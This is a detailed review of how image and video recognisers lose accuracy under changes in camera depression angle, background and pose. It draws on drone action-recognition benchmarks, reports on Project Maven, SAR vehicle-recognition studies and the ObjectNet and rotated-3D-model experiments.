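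UAV-Human doesn't record the camera's exact position and direction for every video, so they had to estimate the angles. They ran four frames per second of video through Depth Anything 3, a model that estimates how far away each part of a scene is and where the camera is pointing. They then fitted a plane to the points most likely to be ground and measured how steeply the camera looked down at it. Shadows or a person in the way can spoil the fit, so they took the median angle over each video's frames, then the median over all videos timestamped to the same minute, which usually share almost the same viewpoint. They also checked these groups by hand, without using the action labels or any model's answers.

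The training set had 13,872 videos and each test set had 3,100. Every action appears equally often in both tests, so a larger share of difficult actions can't explain a lower score on the steep views. All the models were pretrained on Kinetics-400, a general collection of human-action videos. For each test video, a model scored 15 excerpts (five stretches of time, each cropped in three ways) and averaged the scores. Random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time.

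| Model | Accuracy at 0–30° | Accuracy above 40° | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MViTv2-B | 66.45% | 33.94% | 49% |
| DejaVid | 64.19% | 30.97% | 52% |
| ViViM | 66.60% | 28.56% | 57% |
| X3D-M | 68.45% | 25.45% | 63% |
| ViT-S | 47.71% | 15.58% | 67% |
| FAR | 54.55% | 13.42% | 75% |

Even MViTv2-B, the best of the six on steep views, lost about half its accuracy. X3D-M did best at the familiar angles but came fourth at the steep ones, so an engineer who chose it on its ordinary test score would get 8.5 points less accuracy on steep views than with MViTv2-B. FAR lost the largest share of its accuracy, even though its designers built it for aerial video. The drops are too large to be noise, because with 3,100 videos per test, chance would typically shift each figure by only about one point (somewhat more if many videos resemble one another).

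Xia and colleagues also tested one model, which included their proposed correction method, LATER, on the videos they had set aside between 30° and 40°. Its accuracy there was lower than at 0–30° and higher than above 40°. This is some support for extending Lohn's finding of gradual decline to viewpoint, but three bands are too coarse to confirm it, because accuracy could fall sharply at some angle within one of them.

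The main weakness of the benchmark is that UAV-Human didn't contain enough steep views of every action. To make the two tests match, the researchers added 981 steep videos, nearly a third of the steep-view test. They recorded 967 with a DJI Flip, a small consumer drone, and took the other 14 from the web. They acknowledge that the added videos differ from UAV-Human in background and hardware. So for these videos the camera changed along with the angle, as in the Air Force's test, though less drastically.

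The videos added with the new drone can hardly account for the whole drop. MViTv2-B got about 1,052 of the 3,100 steep videos right. Even if it got all 981 added videos wrong, its accuracy on the 2,119 original videos would be about 50%, still nearly 17 points below its 66.45% at the familiar angles. The same calculation for X3D-M leaves a gap of about 31 points. These gaps are approximate because the original steep videos have a different mix of actions from the low-angle test. Separate scores for the original and added videos would make this estimate unnecessary.

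Camera angle also varies with recording session in this collection. Videos from the same minute usually share a viewpoint, so the low and steep views mostly come from different sessions, possibly with different people, places and light. Xia and colleagues matched the two tests by action but not by any of these. If the low-angle test also contains videos from the same sessions as the training set, near-copies of training videos raise its score, as often happens with random splits. Both effects would widen the gap beyond what the angle alone would cause.

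The experiment also does not show how hard the steep videos are in themselves. If a standing person is treated as a box 1.7 m high and 0.3 m deep, facing the camera, the formula used for the vehicle gives a projected height of about 1.70 m at a depression angle of 20° and 0.59 m at 80°. At 80°, the head and shoulders take up half of that height and the legs nearly disappear behind the upper body, so an action that depends on the legs may be hard for any model to name. Training a second copy of each model with steep views included would separate this difficulty from the effect of the training conditions, as the comparison on wheat photographs did for a change of country, but the benchmark has no training set that includes steep views.

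But many of the test videos may be much less steep than 80°. The paper shows five of the added videos, with estimated angles between 44.8° and 59.0°, and four of the five are below 47°. At 45°, the front of the person in the example still takes up about 85% of the projected height. If angles near 45° are common across the test, limbs disappearing from view are a weaker explanation for the failures, because the models lost half their accuracy or more on bodies that remained largely visible. The results would also understate the loss of accuracy from straight overhead.

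Xia and colleagues blame shortcuts, meaning that the models tied each action to how it looks from low angles. They argue that the problem isn't too little learning, because models can fit the training videos well and still fail on steep ones. This is a reasonable reading, but the models would get the same scores if they had learned real features of the body, such as the angle of an arm, that look different from above. The researchers also measured only accuracy and quantities derived from it, so they can't confirm the part of Simpson's story that worried him most, that a recogniser at a new angle stays confident while it is wrong.

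### Accuracy figures for Maven

Military systems in use might offer better evidence than an experimental program. The best known is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. The most specific accuracy figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the report by the education company DeepLearning.AI, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The training data emphasised deserts, and Maven's success rate fell in other surroundings. It is unclear from the summary how many objects the tests included or whether the analysts saw the same images. The drop followed a change of terrain, so it supports the general point about training conditions but isn't evidence about viewing angle.

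*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book on Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, says that more than half of the algorithms' detections were incorrect in Somalia, where the military first used them in late 2017. This is the share of alarms that were false, whereas the 60% appears to be the share of objects that Maven identified. A cautious algorithm can raise few false alarms and still miss most objects, so the two figures can't establish how much Maven improved in between. Maven also proved useful at least once in Somalia, when it detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen during a raid.

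Newer official statements are mostly about speed. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, said in May 2025 that the time between an object's appearance and its detection had fallen by 80% (Defense One, 2025). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from a Washington think tank, says the software helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. The system combines many sources of data, including the output of Maven's recognisers, so its speed doesn't measure their accuracy, and CSIS gives no accuracy rate. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says Maven's models have improved to "meet or exceed" human performance at detecting, classifying and tracking objects, but it gives no number and doesn't mention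 the conditions in which this holds. The claim may well be true, since the older figures are at least two years old and the models have had a lot of new data, but it can't replace those figures without a test that outsiders can inspect.

Accounts from Maven's users are more informative about what happens when conditions change. For *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) interviewed members of the 18th Airborne Corps and the contractors who worked with them. Soldiers recalled noticing that an algorithm still worked but got worse as the weather shifted. They told the developers, who quickly improved it for a wider range of weather. This was possible because the corps tested new versions in exercises every 90 days with the developers present. The soldiers noticed the drop by watching the results, which would be harder in an operation where nobody knows the right answers.

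The invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 forced a much faster repair. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that Maven's AI wasn't adapted at first to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The Americans gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv, and had technology companies retrain the algorithms overnight. The new versions began to find Russian equipment. Manson gives no accuracy figures from before and after the retraining, but the episode fits Simpson's view that the training data were the problem. The repair also depended on a large supply of fresh images of the right objects in the right conditions, which Defense One said armed forces often lack.

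In the same interview, Manson describes an attempt to move Maven's recognition from satellites to drones, which changes the vantage point as well as the sensor. Developers had used the algorithms to look for objects such as tanks in satellite images. They then tried to build versions that could run on board a drone and recognise Chinese warships, using a huge amount of new data from the Indo-Pacific region. The new versions sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, but the effort partly "fell flat". Manson blames late deliveries, infighting and the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of drone, so it's unclear how much of the trouble, if any, came from the new view.

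## Radar images of vehicles: what each step in angle costs

The steep-angle test in the drone-video experiment combined all angles above 40°, and part of its footage came from a different camera. Radar researchers can measure the effect of angle more finely because some of their collections show the same vehicles from several fixed depression angles. These collections use synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms an image of the ground from echoes collected along a flight path. SAR images look little like photographs, and changes in viewing angle affect them differently than they affect photographs.

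### How the image forms

An aircraft flies past a scene, sends radio pulses out to one side and records the echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it. If the pulses span a frequency band of width B, the radar can separate two reflectors whose distances from it differ by at least c/(2B), where c is the speed of light. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, describe a drone-mounted radar with a B of 1,200 MHz, which gives a minimum difference of 12.5 cm.

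Distance alone can't separate two equally distant points. But as the radar moves, its distance to each point shrinks and then grows in a pattern that depends on where the point lies along the flight path. These changes shift the phase of the echo (its position within the wave's cycle) from one pulse to the next. For each spot on the ground, a computer can work out the shifts that a reflector there would cause, undo them and add up the echoes. Echoes from that spot then reinforce one another, while echoes from elsewhere mostly cancel. The drone flew at 10 m/s and sent about 125 pulses a second, so it took a measurement every 8 cm. Combining the measurements from a stretch of the flight path gives an image about as sharp as one from an antenna as long as that stretch, hence the name "synthetic aperture".

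The last step projects the result onto a map of the ground, and this distorts anything tall. For a distant radar at depression angle δ, a point at horizontal distance y and height z has a range that equals, apart from a constant, y cos δ − z sin δ. If the projection assumes that everything lies at ground level, it places the point at y − z tan δ. A roof therefore appears shifted towards the radar by its height times tan δ, an effect called layover. Behind the vehicle is a strip of ground that no pulse reaches. It shows up as a dark shadow of length z / tan δ. For a vehicle 2 m high, the two formulas give:

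| Depression angle | Shift of the roof | Length of the shadow |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.5 m | 7.5 m |
| 30° | 1.2 m | 3.5 m |
| 45° | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 60° | 3.5 m | 1.2 m |

A shadow in a SAR image changes whenever the view changes because the radar itself illuminates the scene, whereas a shadow in a photograph depends on the sun and stays the same when the camera moves.

Most of a vehicle's brightness comes from a small number of strong reflectors, called scattering centres. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, give a standard model in which the total echo is the sum of the echoes from all the centres. The echo from a straight edge or panel of length L is proportional to sin(x)/x, where x = (2πL/λ) sin θ, λ is the wavelength and θ is how far the radar is from facing the panel head-on. This echo first drops to zero when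 sin θ = λ/(2L), which is only 0.9° for a 1 m panel at a typical wavelength of 3.1 cm. The formula is for a vehicle turning relative to the radar, but tilting a flat panel has the same effect.

Some bright points are less fragile. Where a vertical side meets level ground, the two surfaces form a corner that reflects the waves back the way they came over a wide range of depression angles. So when the angle changes, some points remain, others disappear and new ones appear, and layover shifts the higher ones. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, warn that even relatively small changes in angle may alter which scattering centres dominate.

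### MSTAR's two-degree step

For more than 25 years, most tests of SAR recognisers have used MSTAR, a collection of radar images that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA released in the 1990s. The standard test uses images of ten military vehicles, including tanks, armoured carriers, a truck and a bulldozer, seen from all sides at a resolution of about 30 cm. Researchers train recognisers on images taken at a depression angle of 17° and test them on images taken at 15°.

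This split is by view, which is better than a random one, but the step in angle is tiny. It lengthens the shadow of a 2 m high vehicle from 6.5 m to 7.5 m. In the usual setup, the test set also contains the same individual vehicles as the training set. *When Deep Learning Meets Multi-Task Learning in SAR ATR* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2020) reported a typical accuracy of 99.13% on this test, and Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf found an average of 99.1% across published methods when the test had one version of each vehicle.

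MSTAR contains steeper views of only a few vehicles. The usual test at 30° and 45° has three classes: a self-propelled gun (2S1), a wheeled scout car (BRDM-2) and an anti-aircraft vehicle (ZSU-23-4). The methods that Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf compared averaged 98.15% accuracy at 30°. Wang and colleagues added the T-72 tank and reached 94.01% at 30°. They concluded from this that their network was still "stable and effective" when the angle varied greatly.

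The small number of classes made this look better than it was. A recogniser is right when the true class scores higher than every rival. Suppose the true class outscores any one rival 99% of the time, and the comparisons are independent. The recogniser is then right 98% of the time with two rivals (0.99²), but only 68% of the time with 39 (0.99³⁹). Real comparisons aren't independent, and a few similar vehicles cause most of the confusion, but a test on three vehicles as different as a tracked gun and a scout car still can't show how well a recogniser would separate forty.

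Even on MSTAR, average accuracy for the three classes fell from 98.15% at 30° to 76.32% at 45°, where individual methods ranged from 36% to 92%. In Wang and colleagues' comparison at 30°, four older methods scored between 75% and 80%, down from between 90% and 97% on the standard test. So only the better methods were robust at 30° on an easy task.

### Recognition without the vehicle

A high score on the standard test might not come from the vehicle. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) investigated this with two controls. The background-only control blacked out a square containing the vehicle in every training and test image, and a network was trained on what remained. The target-only control kept the square and blacked out the rest. The paper is a single-author preprint, so its results need checking against other people's where possible.

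On MSTAR, a network given only a 16-pixel-wide border of ground around a blacked-out center of 96 × 96 pixels identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Researchers had known since 2004 that MSTAR's backgrounds reveal the vehicle, and Shaya presents this result as a reproduction with a modern network, ConvNeXt-Small. The reason isn't public, but each vehicle may have stayed on its own patch of ground for both the training and the test images.

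The problem persists in newer data. ATRNet-STAR, which Liu and colleagues built at China's National University of Defense Technology, has 40 types of civilian car, bus, van, lorry and special vehicle. Their drone recorded them in five scenes, at depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. With the vehicle blacked out, accuracy on the collection's standard test was still 63.3%, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

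| Test (accuracy, %) | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, standard test | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 |
| ATRNet-STAR, other images of the training scenes | 96.8 | 75.6 | 94.7 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 |

The 63.3% is partly due to how the standard test splits the data. Shaya avoided making new random splits because images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical, but the official split is itself random. The radar also recorded each view in four polarisations (combinations of the orientation of the radio waves sent and received), so the same vehicle on the same spot may well appear in both the training and the test set. A network can then score well by memorising which vehicle stood where.

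Two other explanations for the 63.3% are less convincing. The position of the blacked-out square might reveal which vehicle it hides, since vehicles in ATRNet-STAR aren't centred. But position reveals very little, because a network given only the outline of the mask scored 5.2%. The vehicle's shadow, which carries a lot of information about its shape, could also stick out of the square. At a depression angle of 15°, the shadow reaches more than 7 m behind a vehicle 2 m high. Shaya doesn't discuss this possibility. But on MSTAR, widening the square from 64 to 96 pixels, which would hide more of the shadow, lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. If shadows explained the 63.3%, the background-only network should also have kept more of its accuracy in new scenes, where it scored just 6.9%, although buildings and trees may have obscured many of the shadows there.

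The last row of the table shows the effect of changing the background. Shaya trained networks on the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on a city, a factory and a wood. Accuracy was 22.8% on whole images and 30.8% for networks that had seen only the vehicle, so the background, which had helped in familiar scenes, lowered accuracy in new ones.

This is an example of shortcut learning, with the ground beside a vehicle as the shortcut. Suppose a recogniser must choose between two vehicles. The vehicle's own features put the correct answer's score 2 points ahead, and the familiar background adds another 3. Softmax turns this lead of 5 into a probability of 0.99. In a new scene, the ground resembles the other vehicle's familiar background, so the 3 points count towards the wrong answer and the probability of the correct one falls to 0.27. Without the background, it would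 have been 0.88.

A shortcut also slows learning about the vehicle. If the background alone gives the true class a probability of 0.95, the slope of the loss with respect to that class's score is −0.05, a tenth of what it would be if the recogniser were undecided between the two vehicles, so the weights on the vehicle's features change much more slowly.

Shaya's background-only figures come from networks trained without the vehicle, so they measure how much information the background contains, not how much an ordinary network uses. Belloni and colleagues, in a 2021 study that Shaya cites, came closer to measuring use by removing the background from the test images of a network trained on whole images. Accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. That drop may overstate the network's dependence on the background, since a vehicle surrounded by nothing is itself an unfamiliar image. The results in new scenes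 are better evidence, because networks trained with the background did worse there than networks trained without it.

Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, found that the background can lower accuracy even when the scene doesn't change. They trained two older networks on MSTAR with more or less of the surroundings visible, and accuracy fell as the visible area grew. In Shaya's test on MSTAR, however, accuracy was slightly higher with the whole image than with the vehicle alone (99.1% against 98.5%). The difference may come from the networks. An accidental connection between background and vehicle is enough to raise a test score, as the 73.3% result shows, so Dong and colleagues go too far in arguing that the background cannot help recognition because it has no meaningful connection to the vehicle.

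Reliance on the background explains only part of the failure in new scenes. Accuracy on whole images fell by 74 points from the training scenes to the new ones, and blacking out the background in the new scenes recovered only 8. Accuracy on vehicle-only images fell by 64 points, perhaps partly because about two-thirds of the "vehicle only" square is ground. The square measures 80 × 80 pixels, while a typical vehicle's bounding box is 45 × 45. According to Liu and colleagues, the vehicles also look different in the complex scenes, because nearby buildings and trees hide parts of them and layover from trees adds extra echoes.

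Shaya repeated the controls with SARATR-X, a foundation model (a large model pretrained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks). Its developers pretrained it on about 180,000 SAR images by hiding parts of each image and training the model to fill them in. ConvNeXt was pretrained on ordinary photographs. The two scored nearly the same on whole images in the standard tests. With the vehicle blacked out, SARATR-X scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, 4 to 6 points more than ConvNeXt. Shaya suggests that filling in hidden patches teaches a model a lot about terrain texture, but hasn't tested this. In new scenes, SARATR-X scored only 16.8% on whole images. On the same test, Liu and colleagues, some of whom developed SARATR-X, reported 19.5% for SARATR-X and 16.5% for ConvNeXt. Which model does better in new scenes evidently depends on the details of training, but neither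 does well.

### Fourteen sets of training angles

Shaya's second experiment varied the depression angle. ATRNet-STAR has four depression angles, which can be combined into 14 training sets that each leave out at least one angle. Shaya trained ConvNeXt on each set and tested it on the missing angles, repeating every run with three random starts. Every set had 230 images per class, divided equally among its angles, so sets with more angles did not have more images.

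Grouping the results by the angle gap, the difference between the test angle and the nearest training angle, gives mean accuracies of 57% at 15°, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. The single-angle results, in per cent, show what lies behind these means:

| Trained at | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | (88.0) | 54.6 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| 30° | 58.5 | (87.8) | 71.0 | 30.0 |
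| 45° | 47.4 | 71.9 | (89.2) | 41.6 |
| 60° | 29.7 | 38.7 | 49.8 | (82.8) |

The figures in brackets come from images held back at the training angle. They are probably a little too high, because those images are a random sample of the training collection and Shaya used them to decide when to stop training.

Averaged over the single-angle networks, accuracy falls from 87% with no angle gap to 58% at 15°, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°, so each 15° step leaves about two-thirds of the previous accuracy. This describes the data better than Shaya's summary of a 15 to 20 point loss for every 15°, because accuracy drops by around 29 points in the first step and only 13 in the last. These results cover only four angles and one collection, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

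Accuracy also varied widely around these averages. At a gap of 15°, it ranged from 36.7% to 72.5%, depending on the angles involved. Networks trained at 30° and tested at 45°, or the other way round, got more than 70% right. Training at 45° and testing at 60° gave 41.6%, which is worse than training at 45° and testing at 15°, where the gap is twice as large. An engineer who knew only that the gap was 15° could at best predict accuracy to within about 18 percentage points.

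Recognition transferred least well to steep views. Shaya tentatively suggests that this is because shadows, layover and the strongest reflectors all change fastest at steep angles. Geometrically, this is true of layover, which shifts a 2 m roof by an extra 1.5 m between 45° and 60° but by only 0.6 m between 15° and 30°. Shadows instead change fastest at shallow angles, shortening by 4 m between 15° and 30° but by less than 1 m between 45° and 60°. If steepness does make recognition across angles harder, the bright parts of the image are a likelier cause than the shadows.

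Some of the lost accuracy may also come from changes in the background. The angle experiment used whole images from the standard collection, in which a network can use the ground a vehicle stands on as a shortcut to identifying it. A new depression angle changes how both the ground and the vehicle look, so the shortcut may stop working. Shaya didn't repeat the experiment with the vehicle alone.

The preprint also reports that training on more angles doesn't help, but this finding is narrow because a network with two training angles had only half as many images at each. At a gap of 15°, mean accuracy was 57.9% with one training angle, 57.5% with two and 56.3% with three. When Shaya tested at 45°, 230 images per class at 30° gave 71.0%, while 115 at 30° and 115 at 60° gave 71.3%. Replacing half of the 30° images with images at 60° therefore made little difference, but replacing them with images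 at 15° lowered accuracy to 63.9%. Engineers who fly extra passes at a new angle would normally keep their old images, and Shaya acknowledges that adding angles might help when there is much more data at each.

Comparing results at equal gaps also leaves out the main benefit of a second training angle, which is that it makes the gaps smaller. For a recogniser used equally often at all four angles, spreading a fixed number of training images over several angles improved the average result. Averaging each row of the table, with the bracketed figure for the training angle, gives 62.5% for the best single angle, 45°. The average rises to 69.8% for a network trained on 30° and 60°, and to 71.6% for one trained on 15°, 45° and 60°.

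Liu and colleagues, who built ATRNet-STAR, provide a check on the preprint's results. They trained a ConvNeXt on all the images at 15°, more than twice as many per class as Shaya used. It scored 63.2% at 30°, 45.1% at 45° and 21.3% at 60°, compared with 54.6%, 41.0% and 22.4% for Shaya's version. Scores fell in much the same way in both tests, although the training methods differed. More data from one angle seems to help at nearby angles but not at a gap of 45°.

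### When only some vehicles are missing

In those tests, no vehicle had training images at the test angle. In practice, a reference library (the labelled images a recogniser relies on) is more likely to be complete for some vehicles, such as an army's own lorries, than for others, such as foreign missile launchers.

To imitate this, Shaya trained networks on images from two angles and tested them at one of the two. Thirty of the 40 classes had 115 training images at each angle. The other ten had 230 at the first angle and none at the test angle. Shaya did this for four different groups of ten, so each class went without training images at the test angle once.

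| Training angle of the missing classes, and test angle | Accuracy when no class has images at the test angle | Accuracy on ten missing classes when the other 30 have them | Accuracy on those 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30°, tested at 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% |
| 15°, tested at 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% |
| 15°, tested at 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% |

At the largest gap, the missing vehicles did much worse when the library covered the others (9.0%) than when it covered none (22.4%). Shaya's explanation is that the model learns to associate the look of a steep angle with the covered vehicles. Every training image at 60° showed one of the 30 covered vehicles, so any feature common to steep images, such as a short shadow, raises the scores of those 30 classes and lowers the scores of the other ten. A missing vehicle at 60° is therefore harder to recognize both because its class scores lower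 and because its appearance is unfamiliar.

The errors fit this account. At the 45° gap, the networks labeled 89.5% of the missing vehicles' images as covered vehicles and 9.0% correctly, so about 98% of the errors went to covered vehicles. That share would have been about 77% if the errors had been spread evenly over all the wrong classes. At a 15° gap the effect nearly disappears, perhaps because the vehicle still looks enough like its training images to outweigh the cue.

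An average over all 40 classes would hide most of the harm that filling most of the library does to the vehicles left out. With the ten left-out classes at 9.0% and the other 30 at 68.6%, overall accuracy at 60° would be about 54%, far above the 22.4% of the network with no images at that angle, so a user might notice only the improvement.

Shaya describes these errors as confident misidentifications, but the experiment counted labels without reporting their probabilities, so it can't show how confident the networks were. The networks' softmax outputs also had no "unknown" option. However, the radar's depression angle is known for every image, so a system could at least flag a vehicle that has no library images near that angle. Simulated radar images could fill some of the gaps in the library, though they differ from measured ones.

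### Angle compared with band and polarisation

ATRNet-STAR also allows a comparison that the Air Force's test didn't, between a change of view and a change in the radar itself. The radar recorded vehicles in two frequency bands, X (9.6 GHz) and Ku (14.6 GHz). It also used four polarisations, including HH, in which it both sends and receives horizontally oriented waves. Liu and colleagues changed one condition at a time, with these results for the two models that were strongest on the standard test:

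| What changed between training and test | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| Band, from X to Ku | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Band, from Ku to X | 84.6% | 89.1% |
| Polarisation, from HH to the other three | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 30° | 63.2% | 58.1% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 45° | 45.1% | 41.2% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 60° | 21.3% | 20.5% |
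| Azimuth, from 0–60° to all other directions | 21.1% | 26.4% |

Azimuth is the horizontal direction from which the radar sees the vehicle. Liu and colleagues conclude that a change of viewing angle matters more than a change of band or polarisation. Even the smallest change of depression angle lowered ConvNeXt's score by about 20 points more than the change of polarisation did. These two tests are reasonably comparable because each used roughly a quarter of the collection for training. The random split used 70%, so part of the drop from 96.0% in every other row may come from having fewer training images.

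For azimuth, as for depression, accuracy depends on more than the size of the gap between training and test angles. After training on directions from 0° to 60°, ConvNeXt scored 36.6% between 300° and 360° but only 26.2% between 60° and 120°, although both ranges border the training range. Most vehicles are roughly the same on the left and the right, so views between 300° and 360° are close to mirror images of the training views. Accuracy was lowest, at 10.6%, between 240° and 300°. It was higher, at 19.9%, between 180° and 240°, directly opposite the training directions, where a box-shaped vehicle has a similar outline.

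The band and polarisation tests probably make a change of sensor look easier than it usually is. The two bands have almost equal numbers of images, which suggests that the radar recorded both on the same flights. If so, a Ku-band test image shows the same vehicle, on the same spot and from the same direction, as an X-band training image, and any shortcut the model learned from the background should mostly still work. The bandwidth and processing also stayed the same. A different radar might well change all of these and the resolution, which Liu and colleagues didn't test.

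## Everyday objects in unusual poses

A drone with a radar can circle a parked van and record it from every side. Ordinary photographs rarely give such full coverage; few show a school bus from underneath, for example. To fill this gap, researchers have rotated three-dimensional computer models and paid people to pose household objects. Turning an object changes which surfaces are visible, just as moving the camera around it would, so these experiments are also relevant to changes in viewing angle.

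### Rotating computer models

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) bought about 100 computer models of objects and kept the 30 that looked most realistic. All 30 belonged to ImageNet classes found in traffic, such as school buses, fire engines and traffic lights. The researchers drew them on a plain grey background so that a network couldn't use the surroundings to identify them. They tested Inception-v3, a standard classifier with 1,000 possible labels. It was right 83% of the time on ordinary upright views, compared with 77% on real photographs, so artificial images were not a problem in themselves.

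They then gave each object random rotations and positions. Inception-v3 labelled only 3.09% of the resulting pictures correctly for the median object. The paper's best-known figure, that networks misclassify 97% of poses, comes from this result. The network was far more accurate on ball-like objects, which look much the same from every side. Cummings's 2021 article opens with examples from this experiment.

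The 97% reflects changes in distance as well as rotation. Most of the random distances were greater than any in the ordinary views, and the correct answers came mainly from nearby objects. To separate the two effects, the researchers ran a second test, starting from poses that the network had labelled correctly and changing one thing at a time to a random value. Changing only the distance caused an error 81% of the time. Tipping the object forwards or backwards did so 83% of the time, tipping it sideways 81%, and turning it left or right 69%. Rotation alone was therefore enough to cause most of the failures.

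The same test also produced the much-quoted result that rotating an object by as little as 8° can change its label. Moving the object two pixels sideways was sometimes enough too. This sensitivity fits Cummings's description of brittleness, in which a small perturbation loses the object. But the test started from random poses that the network happened to get right, and since it got so few right, many of those poses probably lay close to one where it failed. The result therefore doesn't show that a recogniser will usually fail when a familiar view, such as a bus in its normal position, shifts by 8°.

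Inception-v3's confidence was somewhat useful as a warning of errors, with a median of 0.41 when the network was right and 0.21 when it was wrong. But it still made many errors with high confidence. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues were able to select 1,350 pictures in which the network gave the wrong label a probability of at least 0.9. Two other networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, misclassified 99.9% and 99.4% of these pictures. The AlexNet figure is less informative than it looks, because AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of ordinary random poses.

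Adding the misclassified poses to AlexNet's training images cut its error rate on new random poses of the 30 objects from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, the error rate fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had learned to recognise those particular 3D models from all sides, but very little of this carried over to another bus or another fire engine. That is perhaps unsurprising, because the added images showed only one model per class, so nothing in them separated the features all buses share from those peculiar to one bus.

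### ObjectNet

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) tested whether real objects cause the same trouble as computer-modelled ones, using 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of household object. The researchers hired people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to take the pictures at home with their phones. Each person was given a randomly chosen room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of 50 rotations of the object, and a camera position (from above, from the side or at 45°). An animated box on the phone's screen showed how to turn the object, and people matched it to within about 20°. The researchers discarded nearly half of the 95,824 pictures they received, often because someone without the right object had photographed a picture of one on a screen.

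Six networks from 2012 to 2018 were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet's own photographs of the 113 classes the two collections share. The newer networks did better on both collections, but the gap didn't close. In a preliminary test, seven people correctly identified the objects in ObjectNet's pictures about 95% of the time.

Both groups of researchers blame the way people take photographs. ImageNet's pictures come from the internet, mainly from photo-sharing sites, and Barbu and colleagues note that people post only the pictures they want to share. The chairs in these pictures usually stand upright in dining rooms, photographed from the front. Alcorn and colleagues say that image collections reflect photographers' aesthetic tendencies. A chair lying on its back in a bath is therefore well outside the training conditions, and a test set drawn at random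 from the same pictures wouldn't reveal the problem.

This is a convincing explanation of part of the drop, but there are other causes. Photographs in ImageNet often show one object close up, while ObjectNet's show a room with several things in it. In *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji (2021) cropped each of the 18,574 photographs from the shared classes to a box around the named object and tested networks on the crops. Cropping recovered 10 to 15 of the lost points compared with the published results, and 20 to 30 compared with his own runs on the uncropped photographs, which had scored lower. One network's accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%.

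Cropping doesn't change an object's pose, so the accuracy it recovers can't have been lost because of pose. The loss may not all have been due to clutter either. Networks take images of a fixed size, so a cropped banana covers many more pixels than one on a distant worktop, and Borji didn't separate the effect of size from that of clutter. He also judged many ObjectNet pictures hard even for people. Still, he found a large gap after cropping.

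Barbu and colleagues tried to measure how much each condition contributed to the loss by comparing its best and worst settings. For one network, ResNet-152, the difference was about 15 points between rooms, 20 between rotations and 15 between camera positions. However, they ranked the settings separately for each class before averaging, which produces a gap even when the setting has no effect. With about 41 photographs per class in each room and ResNet-152's overall accuracy of 29%, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 13 points between the best and worst of four rooms. For the three camera positions, chance would account for about 9 of the 15 points. Averaging each setting's accuracy over all classes before comparing settings would have avoided this.

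Training on ObjectNet's own pictures improved accuracy, but slowly. The researchers normally forbid such training, but made an exception to retrain the last layer of ResNet-152. Accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with eight photographs per class, and to 50% with 64. On other collections, eight photographs had typically added about 37 points. The earlier layers stayed fixed, so the network could only reweight features it had learned from ImageNet. The result therefore doesn't show how well the network would have done if its training had included unusual poses from the start.

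### Do very large training sets help?

If unusual views are rare because of photographers' habits, a larger collection should contain more of them by chance. Suppose one in a thousand photographs of buses shows the bus on its side. ImageNet has about 1,200 training images per class, so it would contain roughly one such picture. A collection 250 times larger with the same mix would contain about 250. Their share would still be only one in a thousand, but a large network might learn something from them.

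*Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) reports evidence that size does help. Abbas and Deny chose 17 3D models of objects that were easy to recognise upright, including a tank, a forklift and a rocking chair. They rotated each around one axis at a time in steps of 2°, on three backgrounds, and compared the accuracy of 38 networks on views within 10° of upright with their accuracy on all other views. Every network was less accurate on the unusual views, by an average of 29.5 points.

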